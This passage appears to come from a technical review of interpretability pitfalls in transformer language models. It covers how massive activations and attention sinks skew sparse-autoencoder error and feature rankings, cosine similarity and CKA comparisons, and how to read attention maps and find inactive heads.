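In Qwen2.5 7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained. The formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models that Delisle and Tan checked, including these five:

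| | $w$ | unexplained, as reported | unexplained outside the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen autoencoder has the best reported score of the five and the Gemma autoencoder has the worst, but outside the top direction, Qwen's ranks last and Gemma's ranks second.

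### Removing the top direction before training

Delisle and Tan use a remedy they call bypass. They subtract each vector's component along the strongest direction, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back before the vector returns to the model. The model keeps the signal that supports its sinks, and the autoencoder no longer has to reconstruct it.

They also tried a simpler correction that needs no retraining. It removes from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the top direction is 0.01 or more, which is between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features in use.

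| Share of features that recur | all features | top 50 | top 50, aligned features dropped | top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Across all the affected models, bypass raised the top-50 figure from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The overall rate at which features recur hardly changed, staying between 44% and 68%, so bypass corrects the ranking but does not make the whole set of features stable.

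Reconstruction error outside the top direction also fell, by a third in Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, a standard autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 coefficients on features partly aligned with that direction. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but in Qwen2.5 7B almost all of the gain remained when both methods stored the same number of values.

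The corrected rankings also gave somewhat better features for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan copied five features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". Features from the standard ranking never caused the switch in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. Dropping aligned features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

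Other tests showed less benefit. When simple classifiers used 20 features to sort texts by topic or sentiment, bypass changed their average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The researchers also asked one language model to describe each top feature and another to predict from the description where the feature would be active. With bypass, the predictions improved for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but got worse for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, the features that reconstruct the top direction are active almost only at the BOS token. This pattern is easy to describe, which may be why the uncorrected features scored well.

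*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) suggests that unequal vector lengths cause problems beyond the few tokens with massive activations. It compares standard autoencoders with ones that score features by direction alone. Features found only by the standard version had 86% of their activity on the longest quarter of the vectors, compared with 25% for a detector that ignored length. The direction-based version did 14.6% better in tests with simple classifiers, a much larger gain than bypass gave. The gap could be because bypass removes one direction but leaves the other differences in length.

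### Where the problem is mild

The top 50 recurred well without any correction in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the strongest direction accounts for 78% and 70% of the variance, respectively. The problem also disappears in the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where the strongest direction accounts for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 recurred. Llama models fall in between.

Some autoencoder designs also avoid the unstable ranking. An older one penalises the size of the coefficients instead of limiting their number, and 95–100% of its top 50 features recurred in every model tested.

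Many researchers use autoencoders that others have trained and released, and the gap between the reported error and the error outside the top direction varies widely among them. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the error outside the top direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the reported error. It is about twice the reported error for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the reported error for Qwen Scope when the test includes every token. Qwen Scope's developers had left extremely long vectors out of its training data. When Delisle and Tan excluded the longest 0.8% of vectors in the early and middle layers from the test, the two errors in those layers almost agreed. Qwen Scope is therefore unreliable only for tokens with massive activations.

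### Similarity measures that depend on a few dimensions

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier in cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term for each dimension:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_i \frac{x_i y_i}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each dimension's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of the average similarity. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model, one dimension contributed more than 99%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the largest contribution from any dimension was 3%.

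A single very large dimension can dominate cosine similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension averages 180, while the rest average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors that shared the value 180 in that dimension and had nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

Besides adding a large constant term to the similarities, a few dimensions often had the most influence on which pairs were more similar than others. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed from the remaining dimensions explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. When they removed three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23%.

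Some of these dimensions look like an early observation of massive activations. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The dimensions also responded strongly to full stops.

Setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. This is consistent with Llama 2 collapsing when researchers zero its massive activations. They made that change early in the network, while the change to GPT-2 and XLNet came after the last attention block. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that some last-layer dimensions with extreme values do help models predict frequent words. Unlike massive activations, these dimensions have extreme values for most inputs.

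Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This made cosine similarities agree better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary the most. After standardisation, late layers did about as well as middle ones, so part of the apparent advantage of middle layers in earlier studies came from using raw cosine similarity. Comparisons between layers in newer models could have the same flaw if they also use it.

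#### Later comparisons

Whether a model seems affected by massive activations can depend on which tokens a study includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where one or two directions explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, the largest values were only 30–40, and explaining that much variance took hundreds of directions. But Llama 3 8B does have massive activations, mainly at the first token, so the measurements probably left that token out. Leaving it out wouldn't hide the massive activations that Qwen models have at other tokens.

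*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that averages over all tokens had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random ones, and therefore left out the first position. Even then, two measures of how similarly different models arrange the same words gave an odd result. On one of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between words in one model with those in another, trained versions of Qwen2 0.5B and FLAN-T5 scored about 0.01 in their middle layers, while untrained versions scored 0.8. A measure based only on each word's nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18–0.30 for the trained models and 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones.

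Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. These dimensions could explain why the trained models score low, but the untrained models may score high for a simpler reason. He compared at most 48 words, using vectors of several hundred numbers. Random vectors with that many numbers are nearly at right angles to each other in any model, and CKA counts this as agreement. Comparing thousands of words would separate the two effects.

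Some researchers now routinely correct for large dimensions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's vectors for clean and altered text, drops the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA.

### Reading an attention map

An attention map displays a head's weights as an image. A bright column at the first token may mean only that the head is adding almost nothing, as the no-op argument predicts.

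*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes a measure that can distinguish such a head from one that uses the token. It replaces the attention weight $A_{tj}$ with the length of token $j$'s contribution, $\lVert A_{tj} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's vector after the value and output matrices are applied. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a first token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 5% to a token whose transformed vector has length 10. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.5, so the token with 5% of the attention contributes about six times as much as the first token.

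*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, a sink's value vector is typically 5–30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

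A short value vector can also matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value vector as a shared bias that a head adds to every token. Rotating the outputs of other tokens towards the direction of this vector, without changing their length, improved the models' performance.

### Finding the heads that do nothing

The direct way to find out whether a head is idle is to delete its output and see whether the model gets worse. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, by Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, does this for 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers scored every head in six ways:

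- the average attention on the first token
- how concentrated the attention is on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

Each score also has a second version, divided by the average across heads in the same layer, for 12 scores in all. For each MMLU question, the researchers set the output of every head whose score was beyond a chosen threshold to zero, so the affected heads could differ between questions.

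| Heads removable with accuracy within 1% of the original | chosen by attention on the first token | chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models. The last column is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. Output length relative to the layer's average was the best score on MMLU for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. In three models for which the researchers report this score separately, they could remove 8.6% of heads on average using it, compared with 2.6% using attention on the first token. So choosing among scores doesn't explain most of the advantage.

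Attention weight is a poor measure of whether a head is idle. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use its second token as a sink, and OLMo-2 models often use two tokens, so a test of attention to the first token misses idle heads. A head can also produce a small output by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors. Conversely, a head may look idle on the attention map and still produce an output that the model needs. In one OLMo-2 model, only 1.5% of heads could be removed when they were chosen by first-token attention, compared with 19.5% when they were chosen by relative output length.

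The cut-off for attention weight also shifts with the text. To select 15% of the heads in that OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. MMLU prompts run to about 3,000 tokens, and a longer text leaves less attention for the first token. The usual threshold of 0.3 would therefore have missed many of the selected heads. The thresholds for relative output length were close, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA. The supposedly idle heads selected by attention weight were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA, while the location of those selected by output length stayed stable.

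These figures come from multiple-choice tasks, where small changes in the model's probabilities often don't change the answer. The researchers didn't test longer generation, where wrongly deleting one head can spoil all the text that follows. Their best score also doesn't save computation, because the model has to compute a head's output before its length can be measured.

### What to report and check

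The simplest precaution is to report every result with and without the sink tokens. In GPT-2, excluding the first position from the loss used to rank features raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 5.5% to 70%, even though the autoencoders were the same. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, excluding the first position has little effect, so researchers should exclude tokens based on vector length instead.

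The top direction should be excluded from the measurement but kept in the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along that direction with its average in Qwen2.5 7B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. Text length should also be reported. For one released Pythia autoencoder, the error outside the top direction was 8 times the reported error on 128-token texts and 1.5 times on 2,049-token texts.

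A result is also hard to interpret without knowing how the vectors were normalised. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the ratio of the two errors is 10.9 for the original vectors and 1.03 after each vector is centred and rescaled. No single method is safe for every model. Rescaling each token's vector in a similar way raised the error outside the top direction in Qwen2.5 7B from 32% to 47%, while whitening, which evens out the variance across directions, lowered it to 20%. In GPT-2, an autoencoder trained without the longest vectors did about as well as the standard method on ordinary tokens, but failed badly on the vectors excluded from training.

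To interpret an attention map, a reader needs at least the lengths of the value vectors, preferably measured after the output matrix, alongside the attention weights. These lengths don't show direction, and even a sink's short value vector can cancel what the other tokens contribute. If a conclusion depends on a head being idle, the head's total output is a better guide than any single weight, and deleting that output on the same kind of text tests the conclusion directly.
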